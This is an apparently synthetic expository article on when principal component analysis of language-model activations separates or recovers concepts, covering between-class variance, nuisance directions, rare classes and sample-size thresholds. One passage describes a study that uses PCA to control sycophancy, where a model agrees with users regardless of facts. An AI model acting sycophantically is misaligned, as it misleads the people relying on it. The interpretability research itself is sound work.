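# When principal component analysis separates concepts in neural network activations

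## Activations, variance and two meanings of disentangling

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Karl Pearson published it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently in the 1930s. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, apply it to the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. They hope that the leading directions will correspond to concepts, such as whether a statement is true. The practice is decades older than current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

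The leading direction sometimes lines up with a concept, and sometimes tracks something uninteresting, such as the overall size of the vectors. This depends largely on how much of the variance comes from the concept.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer, a list of d numbers. Most current language models are transformers, in which researchers often read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and d = 2,560.

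A researcher chooses n inputs, one layer and one token position, records one activation per input, and stacks the activations as the rows of an n by d matrix X. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, did this for Gemma 3 4B with 85 short statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or undecided. Lee used the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its answer. This gives an 85 by 2,560 matrix at each depth, each with its own principal components.

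Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts, like "a dog" or "the colour red". The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction φ in the d-dimensional space. This φ is the concept direction, along which the activation changes with the presence or degree of the concept. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, the projection φᵀx of an activation x approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to x changes the network's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a similar sum from theory. It treats each concept, such as tense or sentiment, as a hidden variable with a few possible values and assumes that these variables generate the text.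 It then argues that training on next-token prediction produces activations that are approximately linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of those values.

The evidence supports the hypothesis for some concepts and contradicts it for others, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. This matters for PCA because it returns only straight directions. If a network represents a concept along a curve, no single component can match it.

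A concept direction can be estimated from labelled examples by taking the mean activation of the examples with the concept and subtracting the mean of those without it. The difference, δ, contains the concept and anything else that differs on average between the two groups. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how language models represent true and false statements. One of their datasets had statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the truth of these statements correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. On that dataset alone, δ could reflect truth, probability, or both. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, so comparing the two datasets helps distinguish the two explanations.

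### The procedure

PCA has four steps.

1. Centre the data. Compute the mean m of the n activations and subtract it from each row. Without this step the distance of the whole cloud of points from the origin can dominate the result.
2. Form the covariance matrix Σ = (1/n) X_cᵀX_c, where X_c is the centred matrix. Σ has d rows and d columns. For any vector v of length 1, the number vᵀΣv is the variance of the activations along v.
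3. Take the eigenvectors of Σ. Maximising vᵀΣv over vectors of length 1 leads to the equation Σv = λv, and for any solution the variance along v equals λ. The direction of greatest variance is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the first principal component, PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on down.
4. Project. The score of an activation x on component j is v_jᵀ(x − m). Keeping the first k scores replaces d numbers with k, and k = 2 gives the familiar scatter plot.

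The scores on different components are uncorrelated across the dataset. The sign of a component is arbitrary. When n is no larger than d, at most n − 1 components have any variance, so Lee's 85 statements yield at most 84 components in a space of 2,560 dimensions. Most software computes the singular value decomposition of X_c instead of forming the covariance matrix, which gives the same directions.

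Much of PCA's appeal comes from two properties. It needs no labels, so a researcher can apply it to a layer without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. It also has a closed-form solution, so it needs no random starting point and has no training run to tune, and two people with the same matrix get the same components (up to sign, as long as no two eigenvalues coincide). An appendix to *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), a paper on training objectives, recommends PCA on roughly these grounds as a starting point for finding dominant directions and forming hypotheses. Using it only as a starting point seems right, since someone still has to find out what each component corresponds to.

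### Variance between classes and within them

PCA ignores labels, but an analyst who has them can use them afterwards to see where the variance came from. Suppose that a share π of the examples has the concept and the rest do not, and that δ is the difference between the two class means. The overall mean lies between the class means, at a distance that depends on their shares: the mean of the first class sits at (1 − π)δ from it and the mean of the second at −πδ. Weighting each class by its share, the spread of the class means around the overall mean is

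π(1 − π)² δδᵀ + (1 − π)π² δδᵀ = π(1 − π) δδᵀ.

The remaining variance is the spread of examples around their own class mean. Write Σ_W for its average over the two classes, again weighted by share. Then

Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π) δδᵀ.

This identity is exact even if the distributions are not bell-shaped and the two classes have quite different spreads. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (Yata and Aoshima, 2015) gives the version for any number of classes, with one term for each pair of class means, weighted by the product of the two classes' shares. The paper starts from data without class labels, as PCA does.

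The second term is the between-class covariance, S_B. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the between-class variance b = π(1 − π)|δ|². The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the two classes are equal in size and 0.09 when one example in ten has the concept.

Along any direction v of length 1 the identity becomes

vᵀΣv = vᵀΣ_W v + π(1 − π)(vᵀδ)².

PCA maximises the left-hand side, the total variance along a direction. This variance can be high because the class means lie far apart or because examples of the same class vary a lot, and PCA does not distinguish between the two.

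The usual summary of a PCA is explained variance, the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. It measures how much of the total variance the first k components hold, whatever the source. For a question about a concept, a more useful number is the between-class variance captured,

tr(V_kᵀ S_B V_k) / tr(S_B),

where V_k is the matrix with the first k components as its columns. With two classes it reduces to the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between δ and each of the k components. It is 0 when δ is at right angles to all of them and 1 when δ lies entirely in their span.

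The component that explains the most variance can capture none of the between-class variance. Suppose d = 100 and two classes of equal size have means 4 units apart, so that b = 4. The background variance σ² is 1 in every direction, and a nuisance such as sentence length adds τ² = 24 along a direction at right angles to δ. The total variance is then 100 + 4 + 24 = 128. PC1 is the nuisance direction, with variance 25, and explains 19.5% of the total but captures none of the between-class variance. PC2 is the direction of δ, with variance 5. Including it raises explained variance by about 4 percentage points, to 23.4%, and raises the fraction of between-class variance captured from 0 to 1.

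In Lee's data, the first principal component explained most of the variance but had little connection to the labels. At layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores correlated at 0.99995 with the length of the activation vectors. When Lee rescaled every activation to the same length and repeated the analysis, PC1's share fell to 26.1%. The layer did contain information about coherence, since a linear classifier trained with labels on the full activations separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. The 0.69 is a rough figure because the study's 85 statements derive from 17 seed cases. The small sample is less of a concern for the correlation with vector length, which is close to perfect and doesn't depend on the labels.

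### Class separation and concept recovery

The claim that PCA "disentangles" a concept can mean two things. The weaker meaning is class separation, where the classes lie apart in the span of the leading components. Marks and Tegmark found this for their curated true and false statements. They took one activation per statement from a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, centred each dataset's activations, and plotted the top two components. True and false statements fell on opposite sides of the plot. They saw the same separation in LLaMA-2-70B.

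Components that capture all the between-class variance can still separate the classes poorly if the within-class spread along them is large. In the numerical example, PC2 separates the classes well. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the class means misclassifies about 2% of the examples. If the nuisance direction instead coincides with δ, PC1 captures all the between-class variance on its own, but the standard deviation within each class along it is 5. The means are still 4 apart, so the same threshold misclassifies about 34%.

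The measure also misses differences between classes that have the same mean but different spreads, because S_B is then zero. *On unsupervised projections and second order signals* (2022) constructs an example where the two classes have identical distributions in the directions that PCA keeps and differ only in those it discards, so no classifier can do better than guessing after the projection.

The stronger sense, concept recovery, requires each component to correspond to one concept. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes a similar goal, disentangling the factors of variation. In an image, for example, these factors include light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. They tend to vary independently, and a good representation would separate them while discarding as little information as possible. PCA's guarantee of uncorrelated scores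 is only a small step towards this goal, because when two concepts contribute equal variance, PCA can return any pair of orthogonal directions in the plane they span.

Leading components can carry a concept's signal without isolating it. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses PCA to control sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user regardless of the facts. To interpret the ten leading components, the paper multiplies each one by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into scores for output tokens, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. Across three models, the positive directions gave high scores to words of analysis such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The negative directions gave high scores to words of agreement such as "indeed" and "sure", but also to fragments of programming code with no evident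 link to sycophancy. Lists of top tokens are fairly weak evidence about what a direction does, but this mixture suggests that the components do not correspond to agreement alone.

Neither class separation nor concept recovery establishes that the network uses the direction, meaning that its later computation and output depend on it. Lee notes that a classifier trained on activations can read a label that plays no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues require a feature, by definition, to be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Marks and Tegmark accordingly treated their PCA plots as one line of evidence and ran separate experiments in which they altered activations and measured the change in output.

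Nothing in the four steps of PCA favours truth over sentence length or vocabulary, so even class separation needs an explanation when it occurs. In Marks and Tegmark's case, part of the explanation is that they designed the curated datasets to vary little in sentence structure and subject matter, which removes much of the competing variance. It also mattered that they read the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, and statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

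*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the separation depended heavily on the dataset. For the templated statements about cities, true and false began to separate in the top two components around layer 8 and stayed apart through layer 32. For two collections of more varied claims, true and false overlapped at every layer. Classifiers trained with labels on the simpler statements still had some success on the varied claims, so the activations still carried information about truth. Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to differences in wording and syntax, which account for the directions of greatest variance in longer sentences.

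## How large the difference between classes must be

Whether the first component captures a concept or a nuisance such as wording depends on their relative variances. These are simplest to compare with unlimited data, because Σ then has no sampling error. Given the within-class covariance Σ_W, the identity Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ then gives the components exactly.

### A nuisance at right angles to the concept

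The simplest choice is Σ_W = σ²I, the same background variance in every direction. Write u = δ/|δ| for the unit vector along δ. Then

Σ = σ²I + b uuᵀ.

Multiplying Σ by u gives (σ² + b)u, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to u gives σ² times that vector. Since σ² + b is the largest eigenvalue, PC1 is u for any b > 0. This would hold even if the class means were only a hundredth of σ apart, although the two classes would then overlap almost completely.

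Now let a nuisance such as sentence length add variance τ² along a unit vector w at right angles to u. The eigenvalues become σ² + b along u, σ² + τ² along w, and σ² everywhere else. PC1 points along δ only if

b > τ².

If τ² is larger than b, the concept drops to PC2, as in the earlier example with b = 4 and τ² = 24. The background variance σ² does not affect this comparison. For balanced classes, b = |δ|²/4, so the concept is on PC1 when |δ| > 2τ.

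When several nuisances are at right angles to δ and to each other, the concept's rank among the principal components is one plus the number of nuisances whose extra variance exceeds b. Their total variance doesn't matter. A concept with b = 4 stays first against a thousand nuisance directions with τ² = 3 each, even though their combined variance is 750 times as large, but a single direction with τ² = 5 moves it to second. One strong systematic difference between the examples in a dataset is therefore worse than many weak ones.

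### A nuisance that overlaps with the concept

A nuisance direction need not be at right angles to δ. Let φ be the angle between them, from 0° to 90°. PC1 then lies in the plane that contains both, and a direction in that plane at angle θ from δ has variance

σ² + b cos²θ + τ² cos²(θ − φ).

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives b sin 2θ = τ² sin(2φ − 2θ). Expanding the right-hand side and collecting terms gives the tilt of PC1 away from δ:

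tan 2θ = τ² sin 2φ / (b + τ² cos 2φ).

When the denominator is negative, 2θ lies between 90° and 180°. The formula gives 2θ as the direction of the sum of two arrows, one of length b at angle 0 and one of length τ² at angle 2φ. PC1 therefore lies between δ and the nuisance, closer to whichever has more variance. If τ² is smaller than b, the tilt is at most half the angle whose sine is τ²/b. For example, a nuisance with half the variance of the concept can tilt PC1 by at most 15°, which leaves an alignment of at least 0.93.

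Take the two balanced classes of that earlier example again, with |δ| = 4, σ = 1 and b = 4, but give the nuisance τ² = 8, twice the between-class variance. Then change the class shares so that one class makes up only 5% of the data, which lowers b to 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76. The tilt in each case depends on the angle of the nuisance:

| Angle φ | Tilt θ, balanced | Alignment, balanced | Tilt θ, 5% class | Alignment, 5% class |
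|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 20.4° | 0.88 | 27.8° | 0.78 |
| 45° | 31.7° | 0.72 | 42.3° | 0.55 |
| 60° | 45.0° | 0.50 | 57.5° | 0.29 |
| 80° | 71.1° | 0.11 | 79.0° | 0.04 |
| 90° | 90° | 0.00 | 90° | 0.00 |

Alignment can be fairly high even when separation is poor. In the balanced case at 45°, the alignment is 0.72, but PC1 also captures most of the nuisance. If the activations within each class are normally distributed, a threshold on the PC1 scores misclassifies about 28% of the examples. The best straight line on a plot of PC1 against PC2 misclassifies about 7%, because the two components together contain all of δ. On this plot, the classes form two elongated clouds side by side, and the boundary between them is slanted relative to both axes.

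### Rare classes

Making one class rare does not change the class means or the spread around them, so an individual example is as easy to recognise as before if the right direction is known. Only b changes, shrinking with the factor π(1 − π). If there is no nuisance and data are unlimited, the smaller b does no harm.

When there is a nuisance, the class proportions can change the order of the components. If |δ| is still 4 and a nuisance with τ² = 2 lies at right angles to δ, the concept comes first when π(1 − π) exceeds 2/16, that is, when the smaller class makes up more than about 15% of the data. If τ² = 8, the concept can't come first at any class proportions, because π(1 − π) is at most 0.25 and b is therefore at most 4.

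Yata and Aoshima found that the share of samples in each class affected whether PC1 separated B-cell from T-cell tumours in data on the expression of 12,625 genes. With 20 samples of each type, the sign of the PC1 score classified 38 of the 40 correctly, and the two misclassified samples were probably outliers. With all 95 B-cell and 33 T-cell samples, the sign of PC1 no longer separated the types, although two clusters were still visible in a plot of the first two components. Yata and Aoshima later cut the B-cell samples to 33 to match the T-cell samples, and PC1 separated the types again (*Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data*, 2022).

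The factor π(1 − π) does not fully explain this. After removing the two outliers, Yata and Aoshima found that PC1 separated the classes with 16 B-cell and 31 T-cell samples, but not with 62 and 31. Both mixtures are about two to one, so π(1 − π) is 0.22 in each. They attribute the different results to greater variation among the B-cell samples. They estimated the largest eigenvalue of the B-cell covariance at 1.6 times that of the T-cell covariance. Σ_W is the average of the two covariances, weighted by class share, so adding B-cell samples also raises the nuisance variance. This explanation is plausible but tentative, since with so few samples some of the difference could be sampling error.

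By the same mechanism, a class of varied texts that makes up most of an activation dataset can lower a concept's rank among the principal components. The class might have little effect if it makes up only a small share.

### Classes far apart relative to their spread

The results so far assume a single nuisance direction, or several at right angles. For an arbitrary Σ_W there is a simple bound. The variance along PC1 is at least the variance along u, so if v is PC1 and θ its angle to δ,

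b cos²θ + vᵀΣ_W v ≥ b + uᵀΣ_W u.

Rearranging gives

sin²θ ≤ (vᵀΣ_W v − uᵀΣ_W u)/b ≤ λ_W/b,

where λ_W is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_W. If b is 20 times λ_W, the alignment of PC1 with δ is at least 0.95, whatever the shape of the within-class spread. The bound is conservative, and PC1 can align well with δ when it promises nothing.

For the corresponding condition in growing dimension, Yata and Aoshima let d go to infinity with fixed class shares and require the largest eigenvalue of each class's covariance, divided by |δ|², to go to zero. The angle between PC1 and δ then goes to zero, and the ratio of the first eigenvalue to b goes to 1.

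As |δ| grows, the standardized PC1 scores also approach two values. The mean of the class with share π lies (1 − π)|δ| from the overall mean, and the standard deviation along PC1 approaches √(π(1 − π))|δ|. The ratio is √((1 − π)/π) for that class and −√(π/(1 − π)) for the other. These values are 1 and −1 for balanced classes, and about 4.4 and −0.2 when π is 5%. A rare class therefore appears as a few points far from a dense cluster, which an analyst could easily mistake for outliers.

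The condition is reasonable when the classes differ a little in each of many coordinates. |δ|² then grows in proportion to d, and the largest within-class eigenvalue grows more slowly unless many coordinates vary together, as they often do in activations. The condition failed badly at the layer of Gemma 3 4B where PC1 held 92% of the variance and tracked vector length.

It also fails in a second set of gene data, which covers 12,582 genes in 24 samples of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and 20 of mixed-lineage leukaemia. The sign of the second component separated the two types perfectly, while the first component did not separate them. Yata and Aoshima estimated the largest eigenvalue at 0.465|δ|² for the lymphoblastic class and 0.787|δ|² for the mixed-lineage class. The mixed-lineage class makes up 20 of the 44 samples, so it contributes (20/44)(0.787|δ|²) = 0.358|δ|² to Σ_W along its main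 direction. The between-class variance is smaller, at (24/44)(20/44)|δ|² = 0.248|δ|². Here τ² > b, and the concept drops to PC2, as the simple model predicts.

The lymphoblastic class contributes an estimated 0.254|δ|² along its own main direction, slightly more than b. If the two classes varied mainly along different directions, δ might have come third. Either the classes share a main direction, or the estimates from 44 samples are slightly off.

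Yata and Aoshima prove a weaker result that covers this case. If the variance of each class along δ becomes negligible relative to |δ|², some component has an eigenvalue close to b. That component points along δ if no other eigenvalue is close to its own. The theorem does not determine which component this is.

### Separable classes in the last component

The concept can rank much lower than second among the components. Suppose two balanced classes have means 1 apart, and the within-class variance is 0.01 along δ and 1 in every direction orthogonal to δ. The means are then ten within-class standard deviations apart along δ, so a threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one example in a million. But b is only 0.25, so the total variance along δ is 0.26, the smallest of any direction, and PCA returns δ as the last component. With d = 100, the first 99 components explain 99.7%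 of the variance but capture none of the between-class variance. For δ to come first, the means would have to be about twenty within-class standard deviations apart.

*On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Chang, 1983) proved that components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily contain more of the distance between two normally distributed classes. In one of Chang's generated datasets, the information that distinguished the classes was concentrated in the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

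The reason is visible in the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures the distance between the class means in within-class standard deviations, along the direction that makes it largest. If both classes have covariance Σ_W,

D² = q / (1 − π(1 − π)q), where q = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀδ)²/λⱼ.

Each component contributes to q its squared difference in class means divided by its eigenvalue, so a component with a small eigenvalue can contribute a lot. In the example, only the last component contributes, so q = 1/0.26, which gives D² = 100 and the expected D = 10.

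Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, call this arrangement of two flat clouds, stacked along their one narrow direction, "parallel pancakes" and treat it as the representative hard case for clustering with PCA. It is hard partly because PCA depends on the scale of each direction. Stretching the data tenfold along δ would raise the variance there from 0.26 to 26 and make δ the first component, but a hyperplane would separate the classes exactly as well as before.

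The remedy starts by whitening the data, which means centring it and applying a linear map that makes the variance 1 in every direction. PCA can then no longer single out a direction. The algorithm next gives each point x the weight exp(−|x|²/2α), where α is on the order of d divided by the smallest class's share of the data, so that points near the centre count for slightly more. The step after that depends on the class sizes.

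- If the classes are unequal, the mean of the larger one lies nearer the centre. The weights favour it, and the weighted mean of the data shifts towards it, along the line between the class means.
- If the classes are equal, the mean stays where it is by symmetry, and the algorithm takes the first principal component of the weighted data instead.

The second case applies in the example. After whitening, the class means sit at about ±0.98 along δ, and the within-class variance there is 0.04. Nearly every point is about the same distance from the centre along δ, so favouring central points hardly changes the average square in that direction. Along any other direction the values follow a normal distribution, with some points near zero and others far out, so the weights lower the average square by more. With d = 100 and α = 200, the weighted variance is 0.9996 along δ and 0.9950 in every other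 direction, which moves the concept from the last principal component to the first.

After finding a direction, the algorithm projects the data onto it and cuts at the widest gap between points. Brubaker and Vempala prove that this works for two normally distributed classes if, along some direction, the means are far enough apart relative to the within-class standard deviations. Variance in the other directions no longer matters, but the required ratio grows as the smaller class becomes rarer.

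The method's drawback is that the eigenvalue gap is very small. It is 0.0046 in the example and would be about 0.0002 with d = 2,560, as in Gemma 3 4B. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with d. The proof also relies on the classes being normally distributed. After whitening, the method distinguishes directions by the shape of their distributions, so a nuisance variable with two values, such as the presence or absence of a question mark, could produce the same signal as the concept. With labels, the method would be unnecessary, since Fisher's discriminant finds the direction from the class means and Σ_W.

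### More than two classes

For C classes with shares π_c and means μ_c, the between-class covariance is the sum over classes of π_c(μ_c − m)(μ_c − m)ᵀ, where m is the overall mean. The deviations μ_c − m, weighted by the shares, add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. For example, a dataset with ten classes has at most nine independent between-class directions.

If the background variance is equal in every direction, the first C − 1 components span exactly this space, unless the class means lie in fewer dimensions. Brubaker and Vempala credit the result to Vempala and Wang, who proved it for mixtures of spherical normal distributions, where each class has the same variance in all directions but the variance may differ between classes. The result applies only to the span, not to the individual components. For example, with three equal classes at the corners of an equilateral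 triangle, the two between-class eigenvalues are equal, so PCA does not single out any pair of directions in the plane.

The projection is useful because it removes noise without moving the class means closer together. In k dimensions, the squared distance between two points of the same class has a standard deviation of about 2.8σ²√k. For points of different classes, the squared distance is larger by |δ|² on average. To stand out from the noise, |δ|² must be at least comparable to σ²√k, so |δ| must be at least comparable to σ times the fourth root of k. |δ|² equals one standard deviation of this noise when |δ| is about 12σ in all 2,560 dimensions, or about 2.9σ after projection onto nine components.

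Vempala and Wang's condition for classifying individual samples has the same fourth root. As Liu and Tan (2017) state it in *The Informativeness of k-Means and Dimensionality Reduction for Learning Mixture Models*, the distance between any two class means must exceed a constant times the larger of the two classes' standard deviations, times the fourth root of C log(d/π_min), where π_min is the smallest class share. Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017) reported in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that the best known algorithm still required roughly this separation. With unlimited data, the components span the class means at any separation, including those too small to meet this condition.

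Liu and Tan connect the projection to k-means, a clustering method that groups points to minimise their squared distances to the group centres. They prove that if the classes are spherical and sufficiently separated, and there are enough samples, the best k-means grouping after projection onto the first C − 1 components is close to the true classes with high probability. They extend the result to log-concave distributions, a broader family with a single peak.

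A nuisance does more harm when there are many classes. If C equally common classes have means that are all the same distance |δ| apart, each of the C − 1 between-class eigenvalues of S_B is |δ|²/(2C). For |δ| = 4, this is 4 with two classes and 0.8 with ten. A nuisance with τ² = 1 at right angles to the between-class directions would therefore rank below the concept with two classes, but above every between-class direction with ten. Adding classes thus has much the same effect as making each class rare.

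When the means are unevenly spaced, the components can separate one class at a time. Yata and Aoshima order the classes so that each difference between successive means is at right angles to the others and much smaller than the one before. Under their condition on within-class variance, PC1 separates the first class from all the rest, PC2 separates the second from those that remain, and so on. They compared this with gene data from 34 brain samples, which covered three tumour types and normal cerebellum. The first three components showed what seemed to be four clusters, but these were not at the predicted positions, probably because the data did not meet some of the conditions. Even in this case, they recommend projecting the data onto the first few components and then applying a general clustering method, which does not require any single component to separate the classes.

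## How many samples are needed

So far we have assumed that the covariance matrix Σ is known exactly. In practice, a researcher estimates it by computing a sample covariance matrix Σ̂ from n activations. When n is not much larger than d, the leading eigenvector of Σ̂ can be nearly perpendicular to δ, even if the variance along δ is five times the variance along any other direction.

### Noise has leading components too

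Suppose the data contain no concept and no nuisance, only normally distributed noise with variance σ² in every direction. All eigenvalues of Σ then equal σ². Those of Σ̂ do not, because PCA finds the direction along which these n examples happen to vary most, and when d is comparable to n, some direction always has a sample variance well above σ². As n and d grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n, the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ fill the range from σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)² (the Marchenko–Pastur law).

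For d = 4,096, the activation dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, the upper end of the range is 14.9σ² when n = 500 and 54.8σ² when n = 100. A large first eigenvalue alone is therefore not evidence of structure.

### The threshold

The spiked covariance model, which Iain Johnstone introduced, adds one direction of extra variance to this noise:

Σ = σ²(I + β uuᵀ), with β = b/σ².

Two classes with equal background variance σ² have exactly this covariance. If the classes are balanced, β = |δ|²/(4σ²), where δ is the difference between the class means. For example, β = 4 when the means are 4σ apart.

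Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that the largest sample eigenvalue changes its behaviour abruptly at a critical signal strength. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, give the result for real data. If β ≤ √γ, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the upper end of the noise range and the alignment of PC1 with u tends to 0. If β > √γ, the eigenvalue leaves the noise range and the alignment tends to

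(1 − γ/β²) / (1 + γ/β).

Since γ = d/n, the condition β > √γ is the same as n > d/β². With d = 4,096 and β = 4, the condition requires more than 256 examples.

- With n = 100, √γ is 6.4, which is larger than β, so PC1 carries essentially no information about the concept.
- With n = 500, √γ is 2.9 and the alignment is (1 − 0.512)/(1 + 2.048) = 0.16.
- With n = 4,096, the alignment is 0.9375/1.25 = 0.75.

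Reaching an alignment of 0.9 takes about 11,800 examples. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* reports Johnstone and Lu's result that, for a fixed β, the alignment tends to 1 only if d/n tends to 0. These are limits for large n and d, so the transition is less abrupt with real sample sizes.

The square root in the threshold is easiest to understand by comparing examples in pairs. With centred activations and σ = 1, the inner product of two examples averages +β when they belong to the same class and −β when they don't, with noise of standard deviation about √d. For β = 4 and d = 4,096, the signal is 4 and the noise is 64, so one pair gives almost no information about whether their classes match. But each example has about n partners. Someone who knew the partners' classes could add up the inner products with the right signs, and the signal would grow to βn while the noise grew only to √(dn). The two are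 equal at n = d/β², which is the threshold. PCA has no labels, and below this threshold the strongest pattern among the inner products is due to chance.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the threshold from an equation for the new eigenvalue. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d be the sample eigenvalues of the noise alone. The direction u has no special relation to the noise eigenvectors, so its squared cosine with each of them is about 1/d. An eigenvalue λ above the noise range must then satisfy

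(1/d) Σᵢ ℓᵢ/(λ − ℓᵢ) = 1/β.

The left-hand side falls as λ rises, so its maximum is 1/√γ, at the upper end of the noise range. If β < √γ, the right-hand side exceeds this maximum and the equation has no solution above the noise range. If β > √γ, the solution is λ = (1 + β)(1 + γ/β). In the example with n = 500, λ is 15.2, which is barely above the upper end of the noise range at 14.9 and three times the true variance of 5. In simulations with d = 500 and n = 1,000, where the threshold √γ is 0.71, Bandeira and colleagues saw one eigenvalue clearly outside the noise range for β = 1.5, while the eigenvalues for β = 0.5 looked the same as pure noise.

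The alignment formula separates the effect of noise from the effect of missing labels. With labels, we can flip the sign of one class and average all the centred activations. The result is δ/2 plus noise, and the squared length of the noise is γσ² because each of the d coordinates contributes σ²/n. The alignment of this average with δ is β/(β + γ), or 1/(1 + γ/β). The denominator of the alignment formula therefore accounts for the noise that remains after averaging n examples, even with labels. The numerator, 1 − γ/β², is the factor that reduces the alignment further when there are no labels. At n = 500, the labelled average reaches an alignment of 0.33, twice that of PC1.

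A nuisance direction perpendicular to δ acts as another spike. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) show in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices* that, for any fixed number of spikes, each spike's own strength must exceed the threshold. If a stronger nuisance pushes the concept down to PC2, the concept's alignment with PC2 still depends only on its own β.

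Rare classes need many more examples, because β contains the factor π(1 − π) and the required n grows with 1/β². If |δ| is still 4σ but one class makes up 5% of the data, β falls to 0.76 and the threshold rises from 256 examples to about 7,100. In *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*, Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to pairs of examples from the same class. The sample covariance is an average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs, and the difference between two members of one class doesn't depend on the class means. Half of all pairs contain one example from each class when the classes are balanced, but fewer than one in ten do at 5%. Dong and colleagues propose dropping every pair closer together than a cutoff, and prove that this improves on PCA when one class dominates and n is much larger than d. Their proof requires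 |δ|² to be at least comparable to σ²√d, or |δ| of roughly 8σ at d = 4,096, so the method probably wouldn't help in this example.

### Sorting examples without finding the direction

PCA gives each example a score as well as giving a direction, and the two can differ a lot in quality. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive separate limits for them. For normally distributed noise of equal variance, the squared correlation between the PC1 scores and the labels of two balanced classes tends to

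(1 − γ/β²) / (1 + 1/β).

At n = 500 the squared correlation is 0.39, against 0.16 for the direction. The numerator is the same as before, but the denominator no longer contains γ because only noise along a single direction affects a score. Even with the exact direction u, the squared correlation would be only β/(1 + β) = 0.8, since the classes overlap.

The error rate follows from the geometry. If the alignment of PC1 with δ is A, projecting onto PC1 shrinks the distance between the class means by a factor of √A. The noise along PC1 keeps a standard deviation of σ for any new example, whichever way PC1 points. A threshold halfway between the means therefore misclassifies the fraction of a normal distribution that lies more than √(βA) standard deviations out on one side. The score formula gives the same rate for the examples used to compute PC1. For d = 4,096 and β = 4:

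| n | √γ | Alignment of PC1 with δ | Squared correlation of scores with labels | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 500 | 2.9 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 3% |

The contrast between classification accuracy and alignment is sharper when the classes are further apart. With |δ| = 8σ, β is 16, and 100 examples give an error rate of about 2.6%. The alignment is only 0.24, so PC1 is about 61° from δ. If β grows faster than √γ but slower than γ, the error rate and the alignment both go to zero.

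In *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering*, Abbe, Fan and Wang (2022) explain why the scores do so well. They analyse a version of PCA that removes each example's inner product with itself. In this version, an example's score is close to its inner product with the average of all the other examples, each multiplied by the sign of its true label. PCA therefore sorts each example almost as well as a simple classifier that has the true labels of all the others. They prove that when s = β²/(β + γ) is large, the error rate falls roughly as exp(−s/2), and that no other method can achieve a better exponent.

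This may help explain how Yata and Aoshima could sort 38 of 40 tumours by the sign of PC1. In the equal-variance model, a 5% error rate for 40 samples in 12,625 dimensions would correspond to a β of about 36 and an alignment of only 0.08. Gene expression doesn't follow that model, so these figures are illustrative.

A scatter plot with two clean clusters does not establish that PC1 is the concept direction. PC1 may still be good enough for sorting texts, but if its alignment is 0.24, steering a model with it means adding a vector whose squared length is 76% noise.

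### Whether another method could do better

For two balanced classes, no algorithm, however long it runs, can group unlabeled examples better than chance below the threshold β = √γ. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks and Moore, 2017) proves this for normally distributed classes whose means lie in random directions.

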